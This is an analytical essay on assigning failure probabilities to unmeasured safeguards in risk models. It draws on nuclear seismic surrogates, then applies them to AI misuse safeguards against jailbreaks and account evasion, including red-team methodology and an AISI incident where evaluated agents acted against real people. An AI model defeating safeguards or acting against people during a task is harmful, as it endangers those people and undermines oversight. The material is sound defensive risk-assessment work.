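In June 1991, the NRC asked the operators of all US nuclear plants to look for vulnerabilities to earthquakes, fires, floods and other outside events. For earthquakes, most could choose between a probabilistic study and a margin assessment, which checks whether the plant could survive a specified level of shaking. In *Seismic IPEEE Results and Their Use in Risk-Informed Applications*, Hardy, Kassawara and colleagues reviewed 75 submissions covering 110 reactors and found that 28 of the submissions used probabilistic analysis.

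Those studies most often named electrical cabinets, tanks, buildings and surrogate elements as dominant contributors to risk. An operator can bolt down a cabinet or brace a tank, but can address a surrogate only by determining the strength of the equipment it represents.

NRC reviewers objected that in some submissions the surrogate masked the real contributors to risk. They also found that some studies had produced only a bound on the core damage frequency instead of the realistic estimate that was wanted. Hardy and colleagues report that the reviewers blamed this partly on the surrogate and partly on simplified models of the plant's systems and assumed rates of human error. The NRC recommended further studies of how surrogate elements affect the total core damage frequency and the ranking of contributors.

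The NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002) counts 27 probabilistic earthquake studies, one fewer than Hardy and colleagues count. Twelve used a surrogate element, and seven of those, more than half, reported it as a dominant contributor. The NRC calls the seven a small but noteworthy share of all submissions (10 percent), but most submissions were margin assessments, which do not calculate a core damage frequency.

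**The pass mark was often too low.** The second volume of the NRC's report lists the surrogate's capacity at each plant. The surrogate was dominant in five of the seven studies that set its capacity at 0.3 g, and in two of the five that set it at 0.5 g. Twelve plants are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the NRC's explanation. When the pass mark is low, few real components are weaker than the surrogate, so the surrogate becomes dominant.

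The 0.3 g figure came from the margin assessments, in which most plants had to show they could survive that level of shaking. It was a reasonable threshold for a yes-or-no question, but using it as a capacity in a frequency calculation implied that everything that had passed might be only just strong enough. The NRC observes that earlier probabilistic studies had generally screened at higher levels.

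Individual plants show how differently the same problem can matter:

- At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the surrogate was the leading contributor, ahead of the off-site power supply and the emergency diesel generators. Yet the walk-through had found no fundamental weakness. Nobody could tell from the ranking whether the plant had a weak point among the screened equipment or merely a low pass mark.
- Indian Point 3 in New York had the highest calculated risk of any plant then still in operation, at 59 cases of core damage per million years with EPRI's hazard curves. A surrogate at 0.3 g was among its dominant contributors, so an unknown part of the 59 may have been an artefact.
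- At Nine Mile Point 2, also in New York, the surrogate was dominant too, but the total was only 0.25 per million years. The ranking was uninformative, but the conclusion that the risk was low was safe.
- Haddam Neck in Connecticut also used a surrogate at 0.3 g, and there it was not dominant. The NRC's tables list 30 earthquake-related weak points at the plant and a calculated risk of 230 per million years, the highest of all. The surrogate was inconspicuous because so much of the real equipment was weaker.

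Haddam Neck illustrates why a surrogate's small contribution to estimated risk is weak evidence that it was chosen well. In a poor plant, a badly chosen surrogate may go unnoticed and dominate the risk estimate only after the operator has repaired everything else.

A surrogate with a sensible capacity can also understate the risk from the screened equipment if it is in the wrong place in the model, for example where it causes core damage only if a second component also fails. The NRC accepts a surrogate element only if the screening threshold is high enough, the surrogate's capacity is consistent with that threshold, and the analyst has placed it properly in the plant model. As a rule of thumb, it considers the practice probably reasonable when the surrogate's failure leads to core damage and the surrogate still contributes little to the total risk.

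The NRC judged that the seven studies could still identify unusually weak equipment and show that the risk was low, though their identification and ranking of the main contributors had suffered most. Its judgment about the total risk is fair, because an upper bound is enough to show that a risk is small. But the program was meant to find vulnerabilities, and for that the ranking mattered more than the total. The NRC also acknowledged that nobody had investigated the effects of surrogate elements in adequate detail, and that it had issued no guidelines on their use.

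### Keeping screened items in the model individually

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC asked operators to reassess their earthquake risk. EPRI wrote guidance for this work, with Kennedy among the principal investigators. The guidance advises against choosing a low screening level such as 0.3 g, as some plants did in the 1990s. Under the new guidance, each screened item stays in the model under its own name, with the screening capacity or a higher one if somebody has calculated it. Only inherently rugged items are left out.

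EPRI gives several reasons. Individual entries make it easier to rank the sequences of failures that lead to core damage. They also cover items that are harmless today but may become important when the operator alters the plant. And they account for the possible cumulative effect of many screened items, which a single surrogate can understate.

Salmon and Whittaker show how large such an effect can be with two failures. They modelled a component that could fail in two ways, with median capacities of 2.85 g and 3.00 g. When the two were weakly correlated, counting only the weaker one gave 43 failures per million years, and counting both gave 57. When they were strongly correlated, the figures were 35 and 38. The same arithmetic applies to two separate pieces of equipment. One surrogate element can represent a hundred items accurately if they would all fail together, or if nearly all of them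 are much stronger than the pass mark. Otherwise it leaves out the chance that any one of them might fail.

Separate entries also account for the plant's layout. If a pump and a tank both enter at the screening capacity, but only the pump has a backup, the tank will contribute more to the risk, and an importance measure can identify it. A single surrogate would treat the two alike. In the 1990s, the Oconee plant in South Carolina partly separated its entries by using two surrogates, one for its auxiliary building and one for its standby shutdown facility. Both were dominant, but the engineers knew which buildings to examine.

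Many entries at a pessimistic capacity can inflate a model's total, so the screening level must still be high. If an item at that level proves significant, EPRI requires a detailed fragility calculation for it. Ravindra and Budnitz propose a similar order of work in *Derivation of Seismic Risk Estimates from Seismic Margin Assessments* for a plant in which everything passed. The analyst first assumes that the plant is only as strong as the screening level, then refines the estimate only if the result exceeds one case of core damage per million years.

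### How far the analogy with AI holds

Much of this applies directly to AI safeguards. Passing a test does not justify removing a safeguard from the model, because the test covered attacks only up to a certain strength. An analyst also needs to know the demand to judge a surrogate's capacity. A classifier that takes 40 hours to bypass resembles equipment with a capacity of 0.3 g, which was nearly adequate at one site and far too weak at another. Leaving the most skilled attackers out of the model would have the same effect as cutting off the hazard curve at 1 g. An analyst who uses one surrogate for "all other safeguards" should also expect the problem that Calvert Cliffs had, because a large contribution from that surrogate would not show which safeguard to test first.

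However, the evidence for the two kinds of surrogate differs. Engineers had inspected the screened equipment and judged it strong, so they had good reason to think each item would exceed the capacity assigned to the surrogate element. The closest counterpart in AI is a bounded safeguard, which has also passed a test. A surrogate for an untested account review is supported only by argument.

Analysts also know much less about attackers than about earthquakes. Fifteen plants calculated their risk with two sets of hazard curves, one from EPRI and one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The NRC found that the two risk estimates agreed within a factor of ten at all but one plant, and that the choice of curves barely affected how the contributors to risk ranked. AI risk modellers have no comparable public record of attacks.

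The most serious difference is that earthquakes do not adapt. The hazard and fragility curves in the integral are independent because strong shaking is equally frequent whether the plant's pumps are sturdy or flimsy, whereas attackers look for the flimsy part. The NRC's program excluded sabotage and terrorism, so its record is no evidence of how surrogates perform against an opponent.

In the earlier example, two routes each received 100 attempts a year, and the model gave 60 successes using a surrogate miss rate of 0.5 for account review. Suppose that 0.5 is exactly right, and that the attackers at the chat window notice the other route is easier. If they all switch, all 200 attempts face account review and 100 succeed. The model's total was too low, even though the analyst's failure probability was not, because the model held the number of attempts on each route fixed.

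## Choosing a value for an unmeasured safeguard

An untested account review has no screening level from which to derive a failure probability, so the analyst needs another basis for choosing one. In the ransomware example, 20 of 200 attempts a year get past the classifier and reach account review, so the calculated number of successes a year is 20 times the chosen probability.

### Zero credit

A failure probability can't exceed 1, so a value of 1 for account review can't be too low, and nobody has to defend an opinion about how good the review is. With this value, the model gives 20 successes a year.

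In some settings, a value of 1, which gives the safeguard no credit, is accurate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off, as part of its testing procedure, during an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. A model of the risk from OpenAI's public product could reasonably give those safeguards some credit, but a model of the risk from its internal testing should give them none. The same applies to outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, and in July 2026 agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records such behaviour in 10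 of 122 runs.

Evaluators switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them. For Zero Energy, the hardest of its simulated company networks, AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and gave them a single objective, administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The arithmetic that bounds the failure rate after runs without failures also bounds the success rate after runs without successes. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 successes in 12 runs put the success rate above 0.78 with 95 percent confidence, on that network and under those conditions.

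Multiplying that success rate by a safeguard failure probability of 1 doesn't give an upper bound on risk, because the test gives only a lower bound on capability. AISI thinks that better tooling, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). More generally, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks, evaluations and red teaming can establish only lower bounds on what a system can do, since a failed attempt to demonstrate a capability doesn't prove its absence.

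Other conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. The network had automated endpoint protection but no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off some Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation. It also had no cloud services and no real users. So the success rate could be too low or far too high, depending on the real attack.

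Capability is also only one input to a risk model. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which suggests that many attackers could afford to try, but doesn't show how many would, how often, or what damage they would do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That seems the right use of such a test, which can show that an old estimate of attackers' abilities is out of date but can't supply the new risk figure.

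The main objection to zero credit is that it discards evidence. GPT-6 Astra let through about a fifth as many of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak requests as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but an analyst who gives refusals zero credit enters 1 for both models, as if neither refused anything. Because Astra is also more capable, its calculated risk can then only be higher than Sol's. Zero credit also ignores OpenAI's refusal of a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

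The 20 successes also don't show what would happen if the developer removed account review. The 200 attempts were made with account review in place, which may have deterred some people, so more might try without it. Giving account review zero credit therefore produces a cautious estimate for the current system, but not necessarily for the system without account review.

### A fixed cap on credit

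Some industries have rules that limit how much credit a safeguard can receive. In layer of protection analysis, which chemical and other process plants use, the analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each safeguard that could stop the accident. If a compressor fails once in ten years and two independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, the accident happens once in 1,000 years.

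The method is quick because its rules for crediting a safeguard are strict. According to teaching material from Purdue University, an independent protection layer must be designed specifically for the hazard, be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, cut the risk at least tenfold, and be auditable. Training and preventive maintenance don't qualify, and the analyst may credit the operator only once. If the initiating event is the failure of a control loop, the analyst can't credit equipment from the same loop.

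Here a safeguard must reduce risk by at least a factor of ten to receive any credit. An account review that catches half of the attackers would be worth having, but it would receive none. Ten is also the maximum for the basic process control system, the ordinary equipment that keeps a plant running. According to the consultancy Kenexis, a clause in the industry's safety standard sets this maximum, with a further limit of two items per scenario. Analysts therefore either assign a control system a failure probability of 0.1 or give it no credit, however well its owner thinks it performs.

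The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets similar limits for software, whose reliability is hard to quantify. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, contains three that matter here:

- A claim for a computer-based system should generally go no lower than about 0.3 failures per demand without a robust justification.
- Several low-integrity systems that contribute to stopping the same accident should together claim no better than about 0.1.
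- With current techniques, no single computer-based safety system should claim better than 0.0001, though future advances in software engineering could justify a lower figure.

To claim a value below 0.3, the operator has to show both that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent assessors examined the finished system and found no serious faults. ONR set the threshold for requiring this evidence at 0.3 so that any claim of around 0.1 would clearly need it. The figure was not derived from a failure rate.

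Account review would get a value of 0.3 under the first of these rules, resulting in 6 successes a year. The joint limit matters when a developer has many weak safeguards. Three unmeasured safeguards at 0.3 each would multiply to 0.027, but under the joint limit the analyst enters 0.1, almost four times as much. ONR is concerned that many small credits can add up to a large one, while the chance of the software systems failing together is hard to determine.

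Neither 0.1 nor 0.3 has a track record for AI classifiers that people are trying to beat. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers, states that its positions remain applicable to AI and machine learning considered for use in nuclear plants. That statement concerns AI that does a safety job inside a plant, so it doesn't support using either number for such a classifier.

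A cap also limits the reliability an analyst may claim, but it doesn't show that the safeguard is that reliable. If account review misses three attackers in five, entering a miss probability of 0.3 gives 6 successes when the true number is 12. So the analyst needs some reason to believe that the true value is no worse than the cap. Where reliability data is missing, ONR asks for a case-by-case demonstration that examines the technical issues, considers precedents in comparable circumstances, involves an independent assessor if the item is complex, and is revisited as knowledge develops. For account review, this might mean documenting what reviewers look for, how quickly they act, and what happened to similar reviews at other companies.

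The advantage of a cap is that two analysts who follow the same rule get the same number, and a developer can't lower that number by sounding confident. The disadvantage is that good safeguards look mediocre. Research for ONR on software in nuclear risk models recommends guidance on splitting digital systems into their separate functions, partly to reduce conservatism, and on using sensitivity studies to find out how reliable the software needs to be.

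### A bound from an expert's confidence

Suppose an expert who has studied a safeguard is 95 percent sure that its failure probability is below 0.001. Entering 0.001 and treating the 95 percent only as a sign of how good the estimate is ignores the remaining 5 percent chance that the failure probability is 0.001 or higher. Work on safety software by Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues shows that this chance can matter a great deal.

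Call the unknown failure probability p. The expert is 1 − x sure that p is no higher than y, and has said nothing else. The chance that the safeguard fails the next time someone needs it is the average of p over everything the expert thinks possible. To find the highest average consistent with the expert's statement, put the beliefs in the worst places it allows. The confident part, 1 − x, goes at y, the top of its range. The doubtful part, x, goes at 1, where the safeguard always fails. The average is then

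(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, this comes to 0.05095. An expert who is 95 percent sure that p is below 0.001 can therefore support a failure probability of only about 0.05, or one in twenty. Nearly all of that comes from the expert's 5 percent doubt, so even lowering y to zero would only reduce the result to 0.05. To support a failure probability of 0.001, the expert could, for example, be 99.95 percent sure that p is below 0.0005. Few people could defend that much confidence in any AI safeguard.

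Doubt adds less to the more modest values in the ransomware example. An analyst who enters 0.5 for account review because it will surely catch half of the attackers has assumed complete certainty. If the analyst is only 90 percent sure, the bound is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.55, and the model gives 11 successes instead of 10. Someone who is 80 percent sure that the miss rate is at most 0.3 should enter 0.44.

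The weakness of the bound is the assumption that a safeguard which disappoints the expert fails every time. If the expert can rule that out, and is certain that p is no higher than some value z, then z replaces the 1 in the formula:

(1 − x) × y + x × z.

If the expert with 95 percent confidence in 0.001 were also certain of the limit z = 0.1, the bound would fall from 0.051 to 0.006. Asking how bad the safeguard could possibly be may therefore be more useful than seeking more confidence that it is excellent.

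### Adding trials without a failure

Testing can also rule out the worst case. A safeguard that always fails would fail its first trial, so one success removes the possibility that made the bound so high. Conservative Bayesian inference, which the same researchers developed, extends this argument to any number of trials without a failure. The analyst still uses only the expert's stated confidence, but now looks for the worst arrangement of beliefs that also fits the test results.

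Suppose the safeguard has passed n independent trials. If its true failure probability is b, it had a chance of (1 − b)ⁿ of passing them all, and it now has a chance of b of failing the next. The most damaging b has to be small enough to have gone unnoticed and large enough to matter. The product b × (1 − b)ⁿ is largest when b = 1/(n + 1), where it is roughly 0.37/n. The doubtful share x can do no more harm than this, so for ten or more trials the bound is approximately

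y + 0.37 × x / ((1 − x) × n).

The table gives the exact worst case for two experts. Both state a limit of y = 0.001, but one is 95 percent sure of it and the other only 50 percent.

| Clean trials | Bound if the expert is 95% sure | Bound if the expert is 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0028 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |

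Ten clean trials reduce the confident expert's bound by a factor of 18. After a thousand, the two experts nearly agree, although their starting points differed by a factor of ten.

Neither bound will ever fall below 0.001, however long the tests run. The expert's statement allows the failure probability to be exactly 0.001, and the worst-case analyst puts all the confident belief at that value. This makes the method unhelpful when y is high. For the expert who is 80 percent sure that account review has a miss rate of at most 0.3, the bound starts at 0.44. If the developer plants ten test accounts and the reviewers catch them all, it falls to 0.31. The ten trials alone put the miss rate below 0.26 at 95 percent confidence. The tests have then bounded the miss rate, and the analyst may as well use their result.

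Against attackers who adapt, the numbers in the first column are hard to reach, because a whole campaign counts as one trial. Five failed campaigns alone leave a 95 percent upper limit of 0.45. If an expert was already 95 percent sure the value was at most 0.001, the same five campaigns give a worst-case average of 0.0045. The two figures measure slightly different things, but most of the hundredfold gap comes from the expert's opinion, so a reader should ask what that opinion is based on. A newly published bypass would undermine this result, as it would any test record.

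Trials of the complete system may be impractical. A 2020 paper by Bishop and Povyakalo, listed in *Research papers* by the British safety consultancy Adelard, derives a conservative bound for a whole software-based system from failure-free tests of its components. A similar approach would suit a developer who can test a classifier extensively but can only occasionally stage a full attack on the live product.

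### Asking a panel of experts

A single limit and a degree of confidence leave out most of what an expert knows. Analysts can ask for more, and ask several people. The most detailed public example in AI comes from the research organisation SaferAI, whose method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each one down into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, from incident reports and other records.
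4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, which so far means benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system at a given benchmark level.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The fifth step produces numbers where no data exist. Murray and colleagues describe a typical question: if a certain benchmark task is the hardest coding task an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a cybercrime group with full access to the system could develop a particular type of malware? The experts answer this question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They first answer alone, then discuss their estimates as a group and revise them, and only the revised answers are used.

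Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for only one of the nine cyberattack models. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills, so Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight. Each simulated expert had a profile, such as a "red team operator" who cares about what works in real environments. One human expert checked the language model's estimates for implausible values.

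To combine the human estimates, the analysts fit probability distributions to each expert's answers. In each run of the simulation, they pick one expert at random and draw all the values from that person's distributions. This keeps each run consistent with one person's view and preserves disagreement among the experts, which averaging would remove.

When experts disagree about a safeguard's miss rate, the risk estimate depends on whether the analyst averages their values or samples from them. Suppose three experts put the miss rate of account review at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.3, which gives 6 successes a year. If the analyst instead draws from one expert at a time, about a third of the runs use a value near 0.6 and give about 12 successes. If the expert who said 0.6 is right, using the average understates the number of successes by half.

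Whether an elicited distribution gives a conservative value therefore depends on which percentile the analyst uses. ONR draws a similar distinction for software. Nuclear risk models typically use best estimates, at 50 percent confidence, while the case that the software is good enough should use 95 to 99 percent. An analyst who wants a conservative surrogate from a panel should take a high percentile, which in the example means 0.6 or more, and state which one.

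Within each step, the experts judge which of the victim's defences AI would help an attacker overcome and which would still work. The developer's own safeguards are assumed to have no effect, so the published results contain no value for a classifier or an account review. An analyst could reuse the procedure with a different question, such as "Of 100 criminal groups that have already beaten the classifier, how many would still have a working account after a month?" This wording specifies the attacker, the time allowed and the safeguards already defeated.

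The reliability of the answers is difficult to judge. In one check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, before sending the set to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three, which is reassuring about gross errors, but the check covered only one reviewer and one set of figures. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI, which is worrying if the analyst plans to use the upper end of their range. When the simulated experts worked from two different benchmarks of similar skills, their estimates of AI's effect differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, though consistent estimates can all be wrong in the same direction.

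Even well-informed people misjudge how reliable a safeguard is. In a recent case, AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage. They also warn that the models probably understate total harm when most of it comes from a few very large losses. The longer-lasting benefit of publishing a number may be that experts can see exactly where they disagree. In the example, someone would ask the third expert why they think account review is so easy to beat, and the answer might suggest a test.

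The choice of panel members also matters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate their probabilities and losses. A US government programme already does something like this for terrorism. It sends insurers a description of an attack, including the street corner and wind direction, and asks what it would cost them. By the same reasoning, the team that built account review should explain how it works, and other people should estimate how often it fails.

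### Bands and intervals

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that anyone can give a precise probability for events without a history. In their method, the assessor chooses from broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writes down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The assessor then looks up the likelihood and severity bands in a matrix with ten levels of risk.

For a single safeguard, an assessor might choose a band such as "fails 10 to 100 percent of the time" or "fails 1 to 10 percent of the time". People who would argue at length over whether the failure rate is 20 or 40 percent can quickly agree on the first band. A band also keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement, as they might with a figure like 37 percent.

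The bands are widest where most unmeasured safeguards probably lie. If account review belongs in the band from 0.1 to 1, the model gives between 2 and 20 successes a year, and using the conservative figure of 20 is the same as giving account review no credit. Bands help only when there is a good argument for placing a safeguard below 0.1, and even then a small disagreement, between 0.09 and 0.11, can change the conservative value from 0.1 to 1.

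Uncertainty ranges also widen when estimates are multiplied. Wisakanto and colleagues break down the probability of a harmful scenario into the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. If an assessor knows each of these only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise developers' safety frameworks for using coarse categories that hide differences in risk. Some of that criticism also applies to their own bands, although these have numerical edges that another assessor can check.

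An interval whose ends fit the evidence avoids part of the problem. The analyst might argue that account review misses at least 0.2 of the attackers, because that share use fresh accounts with nothing to review, and at most 0.6, because the reviewers' other rules would be hard to evade. Running the model with each end gives 4 and 12 successes. With several uncertain safeguards, the analyst uses all the upper ends in one run and all the lower ends in another. This works for both AND and OR combinations, because a higher failure probability never lowers the calculated total as long as the number of attempts stays fixed. The resulting range doesn't show which values are likelier, and an analyst who has no basis for judging that shouldn't add such a claim.

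### Matching the value to the evidence

Depending on the evidence, an analyst can assign the same account review a value from 0.3 to 1. A lower value is better only if the evidence for it is sound. An analyst whose evidence fits several rows can compare the results before choosing a value. The last column is again based on the assumption that 20 attackers a year reach account review.

| What the analyst has | Choice | Value to enter | Successes a year |
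|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, or a safeguard that is switched off or that attackers can remove | Zero credit | 1 | 20 |
| A documented and independent safeguard, with reasons to think it does at least as well as the cap | Fixed cap | 0.3 | 6 |
| One expert who is 90 percent sure that the miss rate is at most 0.5 | x + y − xy | 0.55 | 11 |
| One expert who is 80 percent sure that it is at most 0.3, and ten realistic trials without a miss | Conservative Bayesian inference | 0.31 | 6 |
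| Three experts whose best guesses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 | Elicited distribution, upper end | 0.6 or more | 12 or more |
| Arguments that place the miss rate between 0.2 and 0.6 | Interval, upper end | 0.6 | 12 |
| Agreement only on the order of magnitude, from 0.1 to 1 | Band, upper end | 1 | 20 |

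## Modelling a safeguard by the effort needed to defeat it

Using a constant failure probability ignores differences between attackers. In a capacity and demand model, the analyst describes the safeguard by the hours of work it adds, and the attackers by the hours they are willing to spend. Attackers give up if the time required exceeds their limit, and the analyst derives the failure probability from the share who persist.

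Murray and colleagues give the developer's safeguards no credit in their cyberattack models, but they expect explicit modelling of attackers' access to matter more as safeguards improve. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes one way to model this access. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one relies on an "uplift model", which calculates how much more harm would occur with an AI assistant than without it.

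### The uplift model step by step

The model covers novices who work alone with less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

**Risk without the assistant.** Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, a, and the damage from each success, D. They also draw a time-cost curve, p_none(t), which gives the chance that someone who works for a time t succeeds. Finally, they estimate how long people are willing to keep trying, as a probability distribution with density f(t). The annual risk is

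R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt.

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, from those who soon quit to those who hardly ever do. It resembles the earthquake integral, with willingness to spend time in the place of shaking. (The published equation has the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant here. That must be a misprint, because the definitions call for the curve without AI.)

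**Risk before safeguards.** An assistant that answers every request saves time, so its curve, p_pre(t), rises sooner. Experts draw this curve using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. Putting p_pre in the integral gives the risk from releasing the assistant without safeguards.

In red-teaming, testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer, and plots each tester's fulfilled requests against the hours spent. These curves give E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

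Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test the developer bans nobody, but tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks that stop a banned user from returning. An analyst could also treat account review as a delay.

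**The shifted curve.** Suppose an unhindered attacker makes Q requests an hour, so that r requests take r/Q hours. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) hours and bring the attacker equally close to success:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Each point on the curve moves to the right by the time that evasion takes.

**Risk after safeguards.** Putting p_post in the integral, with the same willingness to spend time, gives R_post. The uplift is R_post − R_none.

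### A worked example

Suppose 200 people a year set out to produce ransomware with an AI model. Their willingness to spend time is lognormal, with a median of 20 hours and a log standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them have a limit between 7 and 54 hours. Without safeguards the task takes 10 hours. If everyone who puts in the hours succeeds, the integral reduces to the share of people whose limit exceeds the time needed:

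share who persist = 1 − Φ(ln(hours needed / 20)).

Without safeguards, the task takes 10 hours and 76 percent of people persist long enough to finish. If the safeguards add 40 hours, the task takes 50 hours and only 18 percent persist. The safeguards therefore fail to stop 24 percent of the people who would otherwise have finished. A simpler model would need this figure as the safeguards' failure probability.

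Now suppose that nobody has measured the 40 hours. The analyst can argue only that an attacker would lose two accounts and need five hours to replace each. With these 10 hours added, the surrogate task takes 20 hours, and 50 percent of attackers persist. The table also assumes that the task takes 100 hours without AI.

| Situation | Hours needed | Share who persist | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
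| No assistant | 100 | 5% | 11 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 76% | 151 | 140 |
| Safeguards, surrogate of 10 added hours | 20 | 50% | 100 | 89 |
| Safeguards, true value of 40 added hours | 50 | 18% | 36 | 25 |

The surrogate overstates the uplift by a factor of more than three, but still credits the safeguards with some reduction in risk. Once the safeguards add more than 90 hours, attackers do better without the assistant, and 11 of them still succeed. The shifted curve leaves out this option, so an analyst should not let R_post fall below R_none.

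A fixed figure of 40 hours also ignores the fact that some attackers get lucky. If attackers are equally likely to find a bypass in any hour and need 40 hours on average, about 30 percent succeed before they run out of patience, not 18 percent. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by using a distribution of evasion times instead of a single value.

Under the same assumption, a long, unsuccessful search gives a lower bound on the average time needed to find a jailbreak. For example, one firm searched for 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests) for Claude Fable 5.1. By the rule of three, the average time to find one is at least 74/3, or about 25 hours, with 95 percent confidence. In the example, an average of 25 hours lets just under 40 percent of attackers through. That percentage would be a defensible surrogate for attackers who are no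 better than the testers and work alone on the same version of the model.

### Which inputs are measured

Only one of the model's seven inputs comes from testing the safeguards.

| Input | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Expert survey | Assumed |
| Damage per success | Expert survey | Assumed |
| Willingness to spend time | Expert survey | Assumed |
| Time-cost curve without AI | Expert survey | Assumed |
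| Time-cost curve with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests | Partly measured |
| Requests per hour | Experts, using capability tests | Partly measured |
| Time to evade the safeguards | Red team, with extrapolation and an adjustment for bans | Mostly measured |

The result depends heavily on how much time attackers are willing to spend, and nobody can survey them to find out. Doubling the median from 20 hours to 40 raises the share who persist through the full 50 hours from 18 to 41 percent. With a median of 20 hours, a log standard deviation of 0.5 gives 3 percent and one of 1.5 gives 27 percent. An analyst can therefore measure the safeguard perfectly and still misjudge the number of people who defeat it several-fold.

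Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Nobody succeeds in less than the two weeks that define an attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests as they would without safeguards, in the same order.
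6. They make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

They concede that some of these are false but hold that all can be made conservative. In their example safety case, the evidence for this is "expert assessment".

The design of the red-team test is the strongest reason to consider this method conservative. Testers may start with the easiest requests, but a real attacker needs particular answers. They can also replace a wrong answer without penalty, while an attacker who acts on one loses time. The developer hires testers for their skill, pays them for breaking the safeguards and gives them at least as much information as a novice would have. Each of these choices shortens the measured evasion time and so raises the calculated risk.

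Assumption 5 is harder to defend. An attacker might skip the requests that are hardest to get answered and do those steps by hand. If that saves 30 of the 40 evasion hours but adds 15 hours of manual work, the task takes 35 hours instead of 50, and 29 percent of attackers persist.

For assumption 6, Clymer and colleagues recommend an upper bound on the number of requests. This is cautious when testing how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks, because each jailbreak then yields more answers before the patch. In the equation for the shifted curve, however, an upper bound is less cautious because it overstates the effort the safeguards add. Suppose the 10-hour task needs 20 requests, and getting each one past the safeguards takes two hours. An analyst who enters 40 requests to be safe adds 80 hours instead of 40, and the share who persist falls from 18 to 7 percent. The analyst should run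 the model with both a high and a low number and keep the worse result.

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They prefer it to having no model, but warn that evaluations with too many conservative choices could raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

### When attackers share a bypass

Each attacker has to spend the 40 hours only if each has to find their own way in. If someone posts a working bypass online, everyone who copies it is back to needing 10 hours, and the attempts are no longer independent.

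Clymer and colleagues examine this case with a simulation. Attempts start on random dates, a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People already partway through an attempt keep their progress and speed up. In the illustrative run, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, which left enough time for a developer who promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month.

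The delay exists because the attempts in their model can last for months. The ransomware task takes 10 hours with a bypass, so the number of successes could jump within a day or two. They acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests or little time.

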